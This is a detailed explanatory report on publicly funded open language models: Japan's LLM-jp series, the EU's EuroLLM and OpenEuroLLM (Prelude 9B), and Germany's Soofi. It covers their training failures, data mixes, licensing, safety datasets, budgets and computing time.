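The next target was a model as large as GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters. In November 2023, during a trial run on ABCI, an AI supercomputer operated by the research institute AIST, the group encountered loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's prediction error from which it may not recover. According to NII's *大規模言語モデルの事前学習* (2024), slides on pretraining from a public symposium, these spikes become more likely as models grow, and developers of large models have little published experience to draw on.

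Training in earnest began in April 2024 with help from GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge. Under this programme, the economy ministry and its technology agency NEDO mainly provide Japanese developers with computing time, and also support trial applications. LLM-jp received time on Google Cloud. NVIDIA describes the set-up on its developer site, including two techniques to keep the training stable. This time the model trained, but far too slowly.

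Oda (2025), in *LLM-jp-3 and beyond*, slides for a course at NII, attributes this to a single setting. LLM-jp used a version of Adam, the usual optimiser, which changes each weight at each step by roughly

change = η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. A gradient measures how the loss would respond if the weight moved. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If the gradients are steady, m and √v are about equal in size, so the weight moves by about η however small the gradients are. This holds only while ε is much smaller than √v. If the gradients are around 10⁻⁶, the weight moves by 99 per cent of η when ε is 10⁻⁸, but by only 9 per cent when ε is 10⁻⁵, the value in Meta's report on Llama 2.

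In LLM-jp's tests, the smaller value made training about three times faster. The group started training its 172B, 13B and 1.8B models again, and the second 172B run finished on 13 December 2024. The same timeline shows a 70B model with no second run, and LLM-jp has not released a 70B model. Oda writes of a "huge amount of loss of compute". LLM-jp reported its tests to other Japanese developers and learned that the same setting had caused problems for others.

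It also published the failed models. NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 172B alpha1 and alpha2* reports that they were trained on 0.7 and 1.4 trillion tokens and perform much worse than the project's earlier models because of ε. Releasing the models is more useful than only describing the failure, because researchers can examine what a known error did to a very large model. However, the record is scattered, and some of it is in talk slides and short notices, partly in Japanese. The Apertus team put its failures into one report.

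### The 172B model and its licence

The second run processed its first 0.4 trillion tokens on Google Cloud under GENIAC. NII's *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters* reports that the centre processed the remaining 1.7 trillion on machines from SAKURA Internet, a Japanese hosting company, with a grant from the education and science ministry. The failed run had presumably used up much of the GENIAC time. Both providers are commercial, so public money was paying for rented machines at this stage.

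The corpus held about 592 billion tokens of Japanese, 950 billion of English, 114 billion of code and one billion of Chinese and Korean. The group used about 400 billion of the Japanese tokens twice, which brought the total to 2.1 trillion and gave Japanese and English almost equal shares. Post-training consisted of fine-tuning on 13 instruction datasets, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO).

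NII called the 172B model the world's largest with public weights and training data. BLOOM is slightly larger, at 176 billion parameters, so the claim holds only because BigScience kept back more than half of its datasets. LLM-jp's licence was open to the same objection as BLOOM's. According to LLM-jp's *Release* list, users still need approval to download the 172B base model and may not redistribute it or use it for certain purposes. The tuned version has its own terms. The less restrictive Apache 2.0 licence covers the other models in the series, from 150 million to 13 billion parameters, and, according to LLM-jp's *Overview of Japanese LLMs*, the two failed 172B models.

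Oda lists licensing among the project's lessons. In 2024 LLM-jp had no written policy, decided each licence through discussion, and drew public criticism for announcing a restricted model as open. In 2025 it adopted a policy of using Apache 2.0 and adding no restrictions unless necessary.

NII saved checkpoints of the 172B model every 1,000 steps and planned to publish them, but does not seem to have done so yet. In November 2026, the release list linked to checkpoints for LLM-jp-4 but none for the 172B model. The series does include eight models of very different sizes trained on the same text, so researchers can compare them to study the effect of size alone.

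### LLM-jp-4

NII released two models on 3 April 2026, an 8B dense model and a mixture-of-experts model called 32B-A3B. Each has a base version and a version that reasons before it answers. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) sets out the criteria behind them, which require that outsiders can obtain every dataset, program and helper model, or build an equivalent from public information. The team wrote these criteria to fit Japanese copyright law and the Open Source Initiative's definition.

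LLM-jp's strictest rule covers helper models, the language models that developers now routinely use to select, rewrite or write training text for another model. Many companies limit what customers may do with such output. LLM-jp accepted only helpers with open-source licences, which excluded OpenAI's closed GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. It also checked how other people had made their datasets and dropped any where it found that an excluded model had been used at any stage, even if the dataset had a permissive licence.

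This made extra work. The team could not use FineWeb-Edu, a popular selection of educational web pages, because its makers had used Llama 3 to grade pages. Instead, the team had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B grade the same 450,000 pages, then trained a small classifier on the grades and ran it over 24.5 billion pages, which took 128 GPUs a day and a half. It rebuilt a mathematics corpus in a similar way with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and got 67 billion tokens where the original had 79 billion. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from using a different model and from unpublished details of the original method. The gap shows how hard it can be to rebuild a dataset from a description alone, which the Open Source Initiative's definition sometimes relies on.

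The biggest change was in the mix of languages. Earlier LLM-jp models had used equal shares of Japanese and English. In 2025 LLM-jp ran experiments on far more text. NII's pretraining slides, *大規模言語モデルの事前学習と中間学習* (2025), describe small models trained first on 15.6 trillion tokens of English and then on 3.5 trillion tokens that included Japanese. Oda reports that a mix with much more English did about as well on Japanese tasks. The team then chose the exact proportions by training a 7.7B model on 13 mixtures. Sampling everything equally would have given 91 per cent English and 3.5 per cent Japanese, so the team repeated the Japanese text and the best English text more often.

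Liu and colleagues' published sampling weights imply that about 15 per cent of the 10.5 trillion pretraining tokens, or 1.6 trillion, were Japanese, compared with about 1 trillion for the 172B model. The number of English tokens rose about eightfold. Oda estimates that only about one trillion tokens of open Japanese text exist, so a project that wants much more data has to get it elsewhere or repeat what it has.

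Between pretraining and post-training, the team added a stage called mid-training, which it had first tried in 2025 on the LLM-jp-3.1 models (NII, *Release of LLM-jp-3.1 Series Instruct4*). The team trained each model on another 1.26 trillion tokens, half from the pretraining mix and half mostly questions with answers, worked mathematics and explained code. The models' context length grew from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens. Much of the code data came from NVIDIA, which generated it with language models and offers it under its own data agreement instead of a standard open licence.

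Post-training again consisted of training on example answers followed by DPO, without the reinforcement learning that many developers now add. For the examples, gpt-oss-120b wrote the reasoning and nearly all the answers, then marked them on five criteria, and the team kept only those with full marks. For DPO, each LLM-jp model wrote four answers to every prompt, gpt-oss-120b scored them, and the best and worst formed a pair. This produced about 155,000 pairs for the 8B model and 144,000 for the other model. The source material included 2,243 Japanese mathematics problems, which the team wrote by hand to match the national school curriculum and gpt-oss-120b turned into about 150,000.

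All of this complies with the rules, since gpt-oss-120b has an open licence and anyone can run the same steps. But the model, which its makers call sovereign, learned to reason and answer largely from an American company's model. The Apertus team also used a foreign model, as a judge, but wrote the charter that the judge applied.

### The Japanese corpus

Most of LLM-jp's Japanese text comes from Common Crawl, the public web archive. For the first model, the corpus group took an existing Japanese extract and removed pages without any kana (the two Japanese syllabic scripts), pages from domains rarely used in Japan, and pages with offensive words. For the second model, it built its own pipeline to process the whole archive from 2013 to mid-2023, which kept 285 billion tokens.

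The pipeline first looks for near-duplicates by reducing each page to a short numerical fingerprint. Similar pages get similar fingerprints, so the software can find them without comparing every pair of texts. Simple rules then catch most of the rubbish:

- Hiragana, one of the kana scripts, supplies the grammatical endings in Japanese, so a page with very little of it is probably a list of products or names and not prose.
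- A page that a zip program can shrink very far repeats itself.
- A page made up mostly of links is probably a menu.
- A small statistical model of Japanese flags paragraphs that it finds very improbable.

The group also removed paragraphs that recur on many pages. To catch harmful text better than word lists can, LLM-jp had annotators label 1,867 long Japanese web texts, of which 767 were toxic. It had not yet used these labels when it filtered the text for the two 13B models.

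Later corpora added sources that only Japanese institutions could easily supply. The National Diet Library gave LLM-jp a list of the addresses in its web archive, which the project used to collect government pages and PDF documents. LLM-jp also added patents, minutes of the Diet (Japan's parliament), summaries of publicly funded research and out-of-copyright books. In November 2025 Kurohashi said the project was also negotiating for 300,000 scanned government documents from the library, containing 13.7 billion tokens, and for classical texts from the National Institute of Japanese Literature.

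LLM-jp sorts every dataset into one of five release levels and may train public models on the first three. It may share first-level text with anyone. It may show extracts of second-level text in a search tool but may not pass the text on. It may use third-level text only for training and fourth-level text only for internal experiments, and it may not use fifth-level text at all.

Two sources in the Japanese part of the LLM-jp-4 corpus fall below the first level. One is a web corpus of 26 billion tokens that the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics supplied under a research agreement. The other is 12.5 billion tokens from Ceek.jp News, which LLM-jp may use only for training. Together they make up about 6 per cent of the Japanese text, so outsiders can obtain nearly all of it but cannot repeat the training exactly.

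These levels follow from licences, contracts and copyright law. LLM-jp's selection criteria do not include whether a website owner has blocked AI crawlers, which was the reason for much of what Apertus left out. Articles from a Japanese newspaper that had blocked such crawlers could therefore be missing from Apertus's training data but present in LLM-jp-4's.

### AnswerCarefully

In 2023 no Japanese dataset existed for teaching models to handle dangerous questions or for testing whether they did. Models tuned mainly in English also refuse many harmful requests in Japanese, but taboos, prejudices and common crimes differ between countries. LLM-jp's safety group therefore made the AnswerCarefully dataset.

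The safety group took its categories from Do-Not-Answer, an English dataset that divides the risks of language models into 61 kinds. GPT-4 wrote the questions in Do-Not-Answer, so OpenAI's terms apply to them, and the group found many of them unnatural. It collected its own questions instead, from LLM-jp members and paid annotators. Skilled annotators then wrote a model answer to each, following the principles of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on AI under Japan's presidency in 2023. The first version, in April 2024, had 945 questions with answers, 762 for training and 183 for testing.

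The group tested the dataset on the second 13B model. Three people rated the model's answers to 61 test questions, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them found it unsafe. The share of violations was 69 per cent without the dataset, 52 per cent with it, and 48 per cent when the training examples were repeated 16 times. The 2024 paper, *LLM-jp*, acknowledges that this was not good enough and that the raters found the scale hard to apply consistently.

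NII reported that 7 of the 172B model's 181 answers failed, fewer than for a 2023 version of GPT-4. That model was much larger and had much longer post-training, but NII did not say in its announcement who judged the answers, so the two failure rates may not be comparable.

LLM-jp-4 was trained on 1,462 questions from the dataset. The team kept the human answers and had gpt-oss-120b write only the reasoning that leads up to them. It repeated the set 16 times, as in 2024, and added about 1,200 to 1,300 safety pairs to the DPO data for each model. On 336 test questions, which GPT-5.4 marked from 1 to 5, the 32B-A3B model averaged 3.70, compared with 3.55 for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, and 4.00 for GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024. LLM-jp-4 had an advantage over both because it had trained on other questions from the same dataset, which showed it what the dataset's creators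 consider a good answer.

### Promises for fiscal year 2026

When NII released LLM-jp-4 in April 2026, it also promised a dense 32B model, a mixture-of-experts model called 332B-A31B, and lightweight models by the end of the fiscal year in March 2027.

The first has probably been released. By mid-August LLM-jp's *リリース*, the Japanese version of the release list, included LLM-jp-4 33B, presumably the promised model under a more exact name. It also listed a revised series, LLM-jp-4.1, in all three sizes. Oda had estimated that training a 32B model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 10 million dollars and 12,000 GPU days. That works out to about 35 dollars per GPU hour, far above the usual price, so one of the figures is probably wrong. The technical report of October 2026 covers only the two April models. LLM-jp has published the 33B model's weights and DPO pairs, but not yet a comparable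 account of how it was made.

LLM-jp had released neither the lightweight models nor the large mixture of experts by mid-November. *LLM研究開発センター(LLMC)の研究紹介*, a 2026 NII poster by 小田 and 劉, lists a 2B model as in development. In November 2025 Kurohashi planned a smaller mixture of experts, 235B-A22B, with training to start around January and run for six months on 64 machines with eight GPUs each. The planned model has since grown by about 40 per cent in total parameters, and its release is due by March.

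## EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM: two projects paid for by the European Union

The European Union funds two projects that do similar work under similar names, and people often confuse them. EuroLLM is a small team funded by Horizon Europe, the Union's research programme. Since 2024 it has released models with 1.7, 9 and 22 billion parameters. OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of 20 partners funded by the Digital Europe Programme, which supports the practical use of digital technology. It began in February 2025 and announced Prelude 9B, its first official model, at the start of December 2026.

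Both projects aim to cover all 24 official EU languages, and both train on the machines of EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that allocates time on Europe's public supercomputers. The projects also cooperate. In the slides *OpenEuroLLM*, the project's coordinator, Hajič (2025), lists EuroLLM among the consortium's informal partners, and members of both projects worked on a dataset that went into Prelude.

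### EuroLLM's tokenizer, filter and training text

*EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves and colleagues, 2025) has 17 authors, who work mainly at Unbabel, a translation company, and at universities in Lisbon, Edinburgh and Paris. Their models cover the official EU languages and 11 others, including Catalan, Ukrainian, Turkish, Arabic and Chinese. The team trained the 9B model on about four trillion tokens, using 400 NVIDIA GPUs on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona, and released it on 9 December 2024.

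It designed the tokenizer first. To build a vocabulary, the software starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words stay whole while Finnish or Greek ones break into pieces. A page in those languages then uses more tokens, so it takes more computation to process and fills more of the model's context. A larger vocabulary helps, but every entry needs its own row of weights at the model's input and another at its output.

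The team chose a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, which account for 1.05 billion of the model's 9.15 billion parameters. It then compared the average number of tokens per word across several models. Llama 3's tokenizer, with a vocabulary of almost the same size, needed fewer tokens than EuroLLM's for English but more for most other languages. Google's Gemma 2 has twice as many entries and did about as well as EuroLLM.

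The team also needed to tell good web pages from bad ones in 35 languages. For English it used FineWeb-Edu, the graded collection that LLM-jp had to avoid. For the other languages, it translated the graded pages with Tower, a translation model that some of the same researchers had built, and kept each page's grade with its translations. It then trained a small multilingual classifier, EuroFilter, to predict a page's grade from its text. EuroFilter scores pages from 0 to 5 and can also grade pages in languages that Tower does not translate. Because it learned from translated English pages, it may undervalue good local writing that looks different from them.

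Pretraining had three phases:

| Phase | Tokens | English | Code and mathematics | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 trillion | 50 per cent | 5 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 2 | 400 billion | 32.5 per cent | 7 per cent | 60.5 per cent |
| 3 | 40 billion | 32.5 per cent | 23 per cent | 44.5 per cent |

The team raised the share of other languages in the second phase to make the model more multilingual, and the share of code and mathematics in the third to improve its reasoning. In both phases it used only web pages with higher scores. Some of the other text came from 37 public collections of translated sentences, including proceedings of the European Parliament, patents, software manuals and the Bible. In the team's own tests, average scores across 11 EU languages rose markedly in the second phase. In the third, scores for science and general knowledge rose even faster, but scores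 for everyday common sense fell slightly. The team attributes this fall to the extra code and mathematics.

### EuroBlocks and the 22B release

For post-training, the team created EuroBlocks, a set of instructions with answers. Part of it came from existing public collections. To cover smaller languages, the team gave a language model a document in the target language and had it write an instruction answerable from the document, then the answer itself. The model was Llama 3 or an earlier EuroLLM checkpoint, so the dataset would not have met LLM-jp's rule on helper models. Of about 4.5 million instructions, 1.95 million remained after filtering, and the team published the synthetic part.

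The second version, which accompanies the 22B model, has 10.6 million examples, more than five times as many as the first. The team had several open models, including DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and Meta's, answer the same prompts again and used a scoring model to pick the best answer to each, according to *EuroLLM-22B*, the technical report of February 2026. About 60 per cent of the examples are in English, 20 per cent are code, mathematics or science, and 20 per cent are in other languages. The team also removed all written-out reasoning from the examples, so the 22B model answers without a reasoning stage.

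*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that the team also published pretraining text with this model, in a dataset called EuroWeb. The 9B release had included the filter and the synthetic instructions, but not the corpus. EuroWeb contains the multilingual web pages, which EuroFilter had sorted into three quality tiers, one for each training phase, with the best pages used last. It apparently excludes the English web pages, translated sentences, code and mathematics, so anyone repeating the training would have to gather those from the sources the report names. They would also need to know the peak learning rate, which the report gives as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ in its text and twice that in a table. The team's published training code may show which is correct.

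The EuroLLM team plans to add speech, images and video next, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*. EuroHPC has granted the team two million GPU hours for this on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany.

### OpenEuroLLM's budget and commitments

Jan Hajič, a computational linguist at Charles University in Prague, coordinates OpenEuroLLM. AMD Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory owned by the chip company AMD, co-leads it. The partners include universities, research institutes, supercomputing centres and companies such as Aleph Alpha in Germany and LightOn in France. Some partners also take part in Soofi, the German project for industry.

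The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* puts the project's budget at 37.4 million euros. The European Commission's page, *OpenEuroLLM* (Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform), gives the EU's contribution as 20.65 million euros, or 55 per cent. National agencies pay part of the rest. Supercomputer time is additional to this budget.

On its website OpenEuroLLM describes its planned models under three headings:

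- "Truly open" means publishing the data, documentation, training and testing code and evaluation metrics, and involving the community.
- "Compliant" means that the models will perform well and be transparent within EU regulations.
- "Diverse" means covering European languages and others of social or economic interest, and preserving linguistic and cultural diversity.

The consortium also promises to share its intermediate results and the software it uses to anonymise data. Hajič adds that the long-term aim is to have benchmarks for every language "in native form", meaning that people have translated them or checked them, including their content. OpenEuroLLM's official timetable, *OELLM's Deliverables*, schedules the first models and the data behind them for 31 July 2026. The final dataset is due a year later and the final models by 31 January 2028.

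### Small models and the language experiments

In June 2025 Hajič wrote that the consortium would choose its data mixtures by experiment. The consortium used an early grant of 1.5 million GPU hours on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, for initial training. When OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced this work, its technical lead, Sampo Pyysalo of the University of Turku, said that tests on small models would guide the design of the large ones.

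OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025) describes the first set, which was a reference point for single languages. Each of the 38 models has 2.15 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens of one language, which took about 3,000 GPU hours. The text came from HPLT, a project that collects web text in many languages. Because the models have the same size, design and amount of training text, researchers can compare how well models learn different languages from similar web text. In August 2025 OpenEuroLLM and the research group Open-sci released another family, with 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on eight well-known datasets so that developers can rank a new dataset against them.

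The experiments on language proportions were larger. The consortium trained models with about two billion parameters on four trillion tokens each, varying the share of each language. The datamix-2b-en model, trained only on English, code and mathematics, serves as a baseline and took about 165,000 GPU hours. OpenEuroLLM's Hugging Face page also lists two larger models, datamix-9b-80-20 and datamix-9b-60-40. Going by the names, other languages made up 20 per cent of the text for the first and 40 per cent for the second.

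OpenEuroLLM's *datamix-9b-80-20*, which describes the first of these, explains the method. The team fixed the combined share of English, code and mathematics and divided the rest among the other languages. Every language got at least 0.05 per cent, or two billion of the four trillion tokens, except Norwegian Nynorsk, which the team counted together with Bokmål. The run used about 700,000 GPU hours on LUMI, more than four times as many as the small English model.

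OpenEuroLLM's March 2026 report, *First year progress and next steps*, explains that the small models were meant to find the best proportions and inform later decisions, but it doesn't give those proportions. The description of the 80/20 model has no scores either. Prelude later used the 80/20 split, so the consortium presumably found that a larger multilingual share gained too little to justify displacing English, code and mathematics. Outsiders can test this, since the weights of both 9B models are public.

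Meanwhile, the consortium looked for more text in the smaller languages. OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* (2025) announced a grant of three million GPU hours on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna, to produce training text by machine. Prompsit, a language-technology company in Spain, led the work with members of both OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes how the team translated 100 billion tokens of good English web text into 36 languages, using more than one translation system for some of it, to produce about 4.8 trillion tokens.

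To test the translations, the team trained reference models in five languages. A model trained on translated text needed about 72 per cent fewer tokens to match one trained on HPLT's native web pages, and when both were trained on 100 billion tokens, it scored about 15 per cent higher. Native text was still better for Norwegian idioms and questions that depend on Norwegian culture. Ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks did not detect differences in translation quality, which showed only when a language model rated how fluently the trained models wrote. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from benchmarks that do not measure the quality of the language.

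Computing time remained the bottleneck. On 12 December 2025 OpenEuroLLM announced that it had received over 10 million GPU hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5, and that it was the first AI project with strategic access to several EuroHPC centres. At two dollars an hour, the hours would be worth about 20 million dollars, roughly as much as the EU's cash contribution. CSCS gave Apertus and related research about the same amount of time. In March 2026 the consortium said it hoped to release an 8B model by the summer and then a larger one.

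### Prelude 9B

The planned 8B model probably became Prelude, which has 9.09 billion parameters. It was released four months after the July deadline for first models, although the consortium's smaller experimental models may have formally met it. OpenEuroLLM's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, describes a dense, text-only base model under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model has no safety training, and the consortium promised a post-trained version within weeks.

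The model's design closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3, including its 36 layers and the way each layer normalises its signals. The consortium trained the weights from scratch, with its own tokenizer, on 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs. According to Sedlák's Czech press report, *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*, these are NVIDIA A100 chips, a generation older than the H100s that EuroLLM used. Pretraining covered about ten trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096, and the team later extended the context to 256,000 tokens.

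The consortium gave Prelude's tokenizer a vocabulary of 262,144 entries, about twice as many as EuroLLM's. The two tables of weights for these entries take up 2.15 billion parameters, or 24 per cent of the model, compared with 11 per cent in EuroLLM 9B. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports a test on 200 Wikipedia articles in each of 38 languages, in which the large tokenizer needed 2.12 tokens per word on average and a version with half the vocabulary needed 2.31. The larger vocabulary therefore saves about 8 per cent of the tokens on average, but it uses about a billion parameters that could have gone into the layers.

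The announcement names nine data sources:

- For web text, Prelude's developers used DCLM and NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, both selections of English pages, and HPLT 3.0 for other languages.
- MultiSynt/MT supplied the machine translations.
- FinePDFs holds text from PDF documents, and Olmo-mix is a mixture from the developers of Olmo.
- StarCoder supplied code, and MegaMath and FineMath supplied mathematics.

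English, mathematics and code make up 80 per cent of the tokens, and all other languages make up the remaining 20 per cent. The model's page on OpenEuroLLM's website labels the 80 per cent as English, which overstates the English share. The page also lists 36 languages, while the announcement gives 35, perhaps because one figure includes English.

This list omits MixtureVitae, another corpus, which the consortium developed with other groups using only permissively licensed text. In March the consortium reported that MixtureVitae matched or outperformed strong datasets with less permissive licences, including DCLM, which is on the list. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Prelude 9B* that the model's documentation includes the summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires. The announcement does not mention website owners' opt-outs, which the Apertus team applied even to old crawls.

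### Annealing and the missing data

Prelude's training ended with annealing, a gradual lowering of the learning rate, which had helped Apertus 8B but hardly helped the 70B model. Each training step estimates from one batch of text how the weights should change, and the estimate is partly noise. A high learning rate makes fast progress early on, but it also keeps the weights from settling once they are close to a good solution.

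A toy case with a single weight w shows why lowering the rate helps. Suppose that the loss is ½w², so the best value is 0, and that each measurement of the gradient contains a random error z with variance σ². One step changes the weight to

w_new = w − η(w + z)

where η is the learning rate. After many steps the average of w² no longer shrinks but settles at ησ²/(2 − η). With η = 0.1 this is about 0.053σ², and with η = 0.01 it is about 0.005σ², a tenth as much. The low rate is slow, however. Apart from the noise, w needs about 22 steps to shrink to a tenth of its starting value when η is 0.1 and about 230 when η is 0.01. It is therefore best to start with a high rate and lower it at the end.

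OpenEuroLLM published its learning-rate schedule with the early checkpoints, while the model was still in training. The learning rate rose to 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 4,000 steps, stayed there until about step 953,600, and then fell linearly over the last 238,476 steps, which cover a fifth of the run, or about two trillion tokens. For EuroLLM 9B, the final decrease covered about 440 billion tokens, a little over a tenth of the run.

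Developers often save their best text for the annealing phase, as EuroLLM's did, because no later training at a high learning rate can overwrite what the model learns from it. That text is therefore especially interesting to anyone trying to explain the model's abilities. When the consortium announced Prelude, it published only the data for the main phase and said in a footnote that it was still preparing the annealing data. Until it publishes that data, outsiders can rebuild only the first four fifths of the run. They can still measure the effect of annealing, because the release includes checkpoints from before and after it.

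### Why four fifths English, mathematics and code

OpenEuroLLM's announcement gives no reason for the 80/20 split, but the experiments suggest some likely ones. The first is a shortage of text. The consortium wrote in March that most European languages lack data, which was why it paid to produce translations. Giving the smaller languages a larger share would have meant repeating their text or using even more machine translation.

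Prelude also saw more tokens in other languages than the percentage suggests:

| | EuroLLM 9B | Prelude 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | about 4 trillion | about 10 trillion |
| Share of languages other than English | about 47 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Tokens in those languages | about 1.9 trillion | about 2 trillion |

The two models were thus trained on nearly the same amount of text in other languages, and almost all of Prelude's additional six trillion tokens were English, mathematics and code. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures* (2025), by a different team, suggests that such an addition does little harm. Its models had 1.1 and 3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens in up to 400 languages. More English did not lower their performance in other languages so long as these still had enough tokens. LLM-jp came to a similar view when it moved to a mostly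 English mix. Much of the knowledge and reasoning that a model learns in English seems to carry over to other languages.

The objection is that this mix suits a European model badly. Cornelißen makes the point mildly, noting that the data covers every official EU language but that all of them except English share the remaining fifth. The consortium has promised to preserve linguistic and cultural diversity, and its website describes a mix "with a European soul". A model trained mainly on English web pages will learn more about American law, schools and history than about their Slovenian equivalents. Translating a page about American tax returns into Slovenian doesn't change its subject, so it also matters how much of the 20 per cent is machine-translated.

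That fifth of the tokens is also unevenly spread. An equal division among 35 languages would give each about 57 billion, but in earlier experiments the consortium set a minimum of only 0.05 per cent of all tokens per language. If Prelude's developers kept that rule, the smallest languages had about five billion each. OpenEuroLLM warns that Prelude performs best in languages with plenty of text and that users should not mistake fluency for accuracy.

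Prelude's good average on multilingual benchmarks only partly answers the objection, because many of these tests are translated from English and a model can do well on them with knowledge it gained in English. The Norwegian results in *MultiSynt/MT* suggest that the losses would be in idiom and local knowledge, which the native benchmarks Hajič promised would test. The consortium has made a start by publishing detailed evaluations for German, Norwegian and Finnish. For now, the case for 80/20 is reasonable for a model that has to solve problems in many languages, but weaker for one that has to know about the countries where people speak them.

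The consortium also appears to be testing how much of the post-training data should be in English. On Hugging Face it has published translations of Dolci, the instruction data behind Olmo 3, along with versions of Olmo 3 7B whose names end in "25EN" and "75EN". The endings probably mean that 25% or 75% of the training examples were in English.

### Speed and the size of the consortium

OpenEuroLLM took about 22 months to release its first official model, Prelude. LLM-jp took five months to publish its first model, which it trained on far less text, and BigScience took about 14 months to release BLOOM. EuroLLM had released its 1.7B and 9B models before OpenEuroLLM began, and the report on its 22B model appeared ten months before Prelude. The gap is smaller if research models count, since OpenEuroLLM released 38 single-language models after five months.

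Critics could object that OpenEuroLLM loses time and money to coordinating its 20 partners. Each has its own priorities, and many decisions need agreement across borders. EuroLLM is also a collaboration of several institutions, but it has far fewer partners. If OpenEuroLLM's 37.4 million euros were split evenly among its partners over three years, each would get about 620,000 euros a year, enough for a handful of researchers but not a large team. The Union funds both projects, so taxpayers may also wonder why they need two multilingual 9B models that cover almost the same languages.

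In the March report, Hajič called it "a challenging task" to create such a model in public and within a large consortium. He credited "especially the core partners" with reaching the first year's goals, which suggests that some partners do more of the work than others. Sedlák links to an earlier interview in which Hajič conceded that everything in the EU takes time but insisted that the project would manage it.

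The project's stronger answer is what its partners contribute. Five of them run EuroHPC computers, so the consortium has people who know the machines. It has put a common catalogue of training data on several of these computers so that each group doesn't have to store its own copies, and its software runs on different clusters, so it doesn't depend on one. Prompsit led the translation work, and the German company ellamind had the original idea for it. A small team could hardly have produced 38 reference models, a translated corpus and evaluation tools alongside a 9B model. The consortium has to deliver those other products to the Union too, so the date of its first model is only one measure of its speed.

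Part of the delay also came from waiting for computing time. The consortium got its large allocation ten months into the project, and Prelude appeared a year later. The Swiss, who could use a partner's supercomputer, had released Apertus long before then. OpenEuroLLM also had supercomputing centres as partners, but it still had to apply to EuroHPC for time on their machines, as a smaller consortium would have.

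### The 32B run

OpenEuroLLM is in the early stages of training a dense model with 32 billion parameters, and its website links to a public page that tracks progress. The consortium has not yet announced a release date for this model, but the project's final models are due by the end of January 2028 and its final dataset six months earlier.

The 80/20 experiment used 700,000 GPU hours for nine billion parameters and four trillion tokens. Pretraining work grows roughly in proportion to both, so a 32B model trained on ten trillion tokens would need about nine times as much, or 6.2 million hours on LUMI's AMD chips. Newer chips, such as those in JUPITER, would need fewer. Even so, a single run could use more than half of the 10 million hours that EuroHPC granted in December 2025, which must also cover Prelude, further experiments and post-training. Hajič said in March that the project still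 needed more computing time for its final models.

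## Soofi: Germany's model for industry

Soofi (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models) trained its first model in seven weeks on a rented commercial cloud. OpenEuroLLM, which shares some German partners with Soofi, waited ten months for its large allocation on public supercomputers. Soofi concentrates on German and English, and its makers want companies to build their own tools on it. They have documented the training in detail but have been slow to release the model.

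### Partners, money and the original aim

The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), a trade body for AI companies, coordinates the consortium. The research partners are two Fraunhofer institutes, IAIS and IIS, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the Technical University of Darmstadt, the universities of Würzburg and Hannover, and the Berlin University of Applied Sciences. Two start-ups, ellamind and Merantix Momentum, also take part. Hannover participates through its L3S Research Center, which works on multilingual data, safety tests and the values the models express, according to the center's *SOOFI Launches*.

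According to its GitHub page, Soofi started in September 2025, two months before the public announcement. heise online's *Soofi* reports that the economy ministry granted the project 20 million euros until July 2026. The grant is part of 8ra, a cloud computing initiative of twelve EU states. According to Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi*, some of the money comes from NextGenerationEU, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Governments had to finish projects under that fund by the end of August 2026, which probably explains the short schedule.

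The KI Bundesverband (2025) announced plans for an open model with 100 billion parameters, larger than Apertus 70B. Businesses and the public could use it freely, and it would comply with the EU's AI Act. The consortium would then build a reasoning model on top of it.

Much of the expertise came from OpenGPT-X, an earlier project funded by the same ministry and led by the same two Fraunhofer institutes. In late 2024 it released Teuken-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. According to idw's *Multilingual und Open Source*, the partners trained it on the 24 official EU languages, put it on Hugging Face and allowed commercial use. Soofi's technical leads, Mehdi Ali, Michael Fromm and Max Lübbering, all worked on Teuken but have given up its broad language coverage. The consortium's pretraining report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and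 colleagues, 2026), argues that models which spread their capacity over dozens of languages leave German underrepresented relative to its economic and scientific importance.

### The model announced in June 2026

The consortium announced Soofi S 30B-A3B on 17 June 2026 and published its report in July. The model has 31.6 billion parameters, less than a third of the original target. In Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe*, the consortium presents it as the first building block of a family of models.

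The report covers only the base model. The consortium has also made preview versions that follow instructions, and two that reason before they answer, named Isar and Rhine. In the team's own tests, the base model scored higher in both languages than Olmo 3 32B and Apertus 70B, but lower than Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B.

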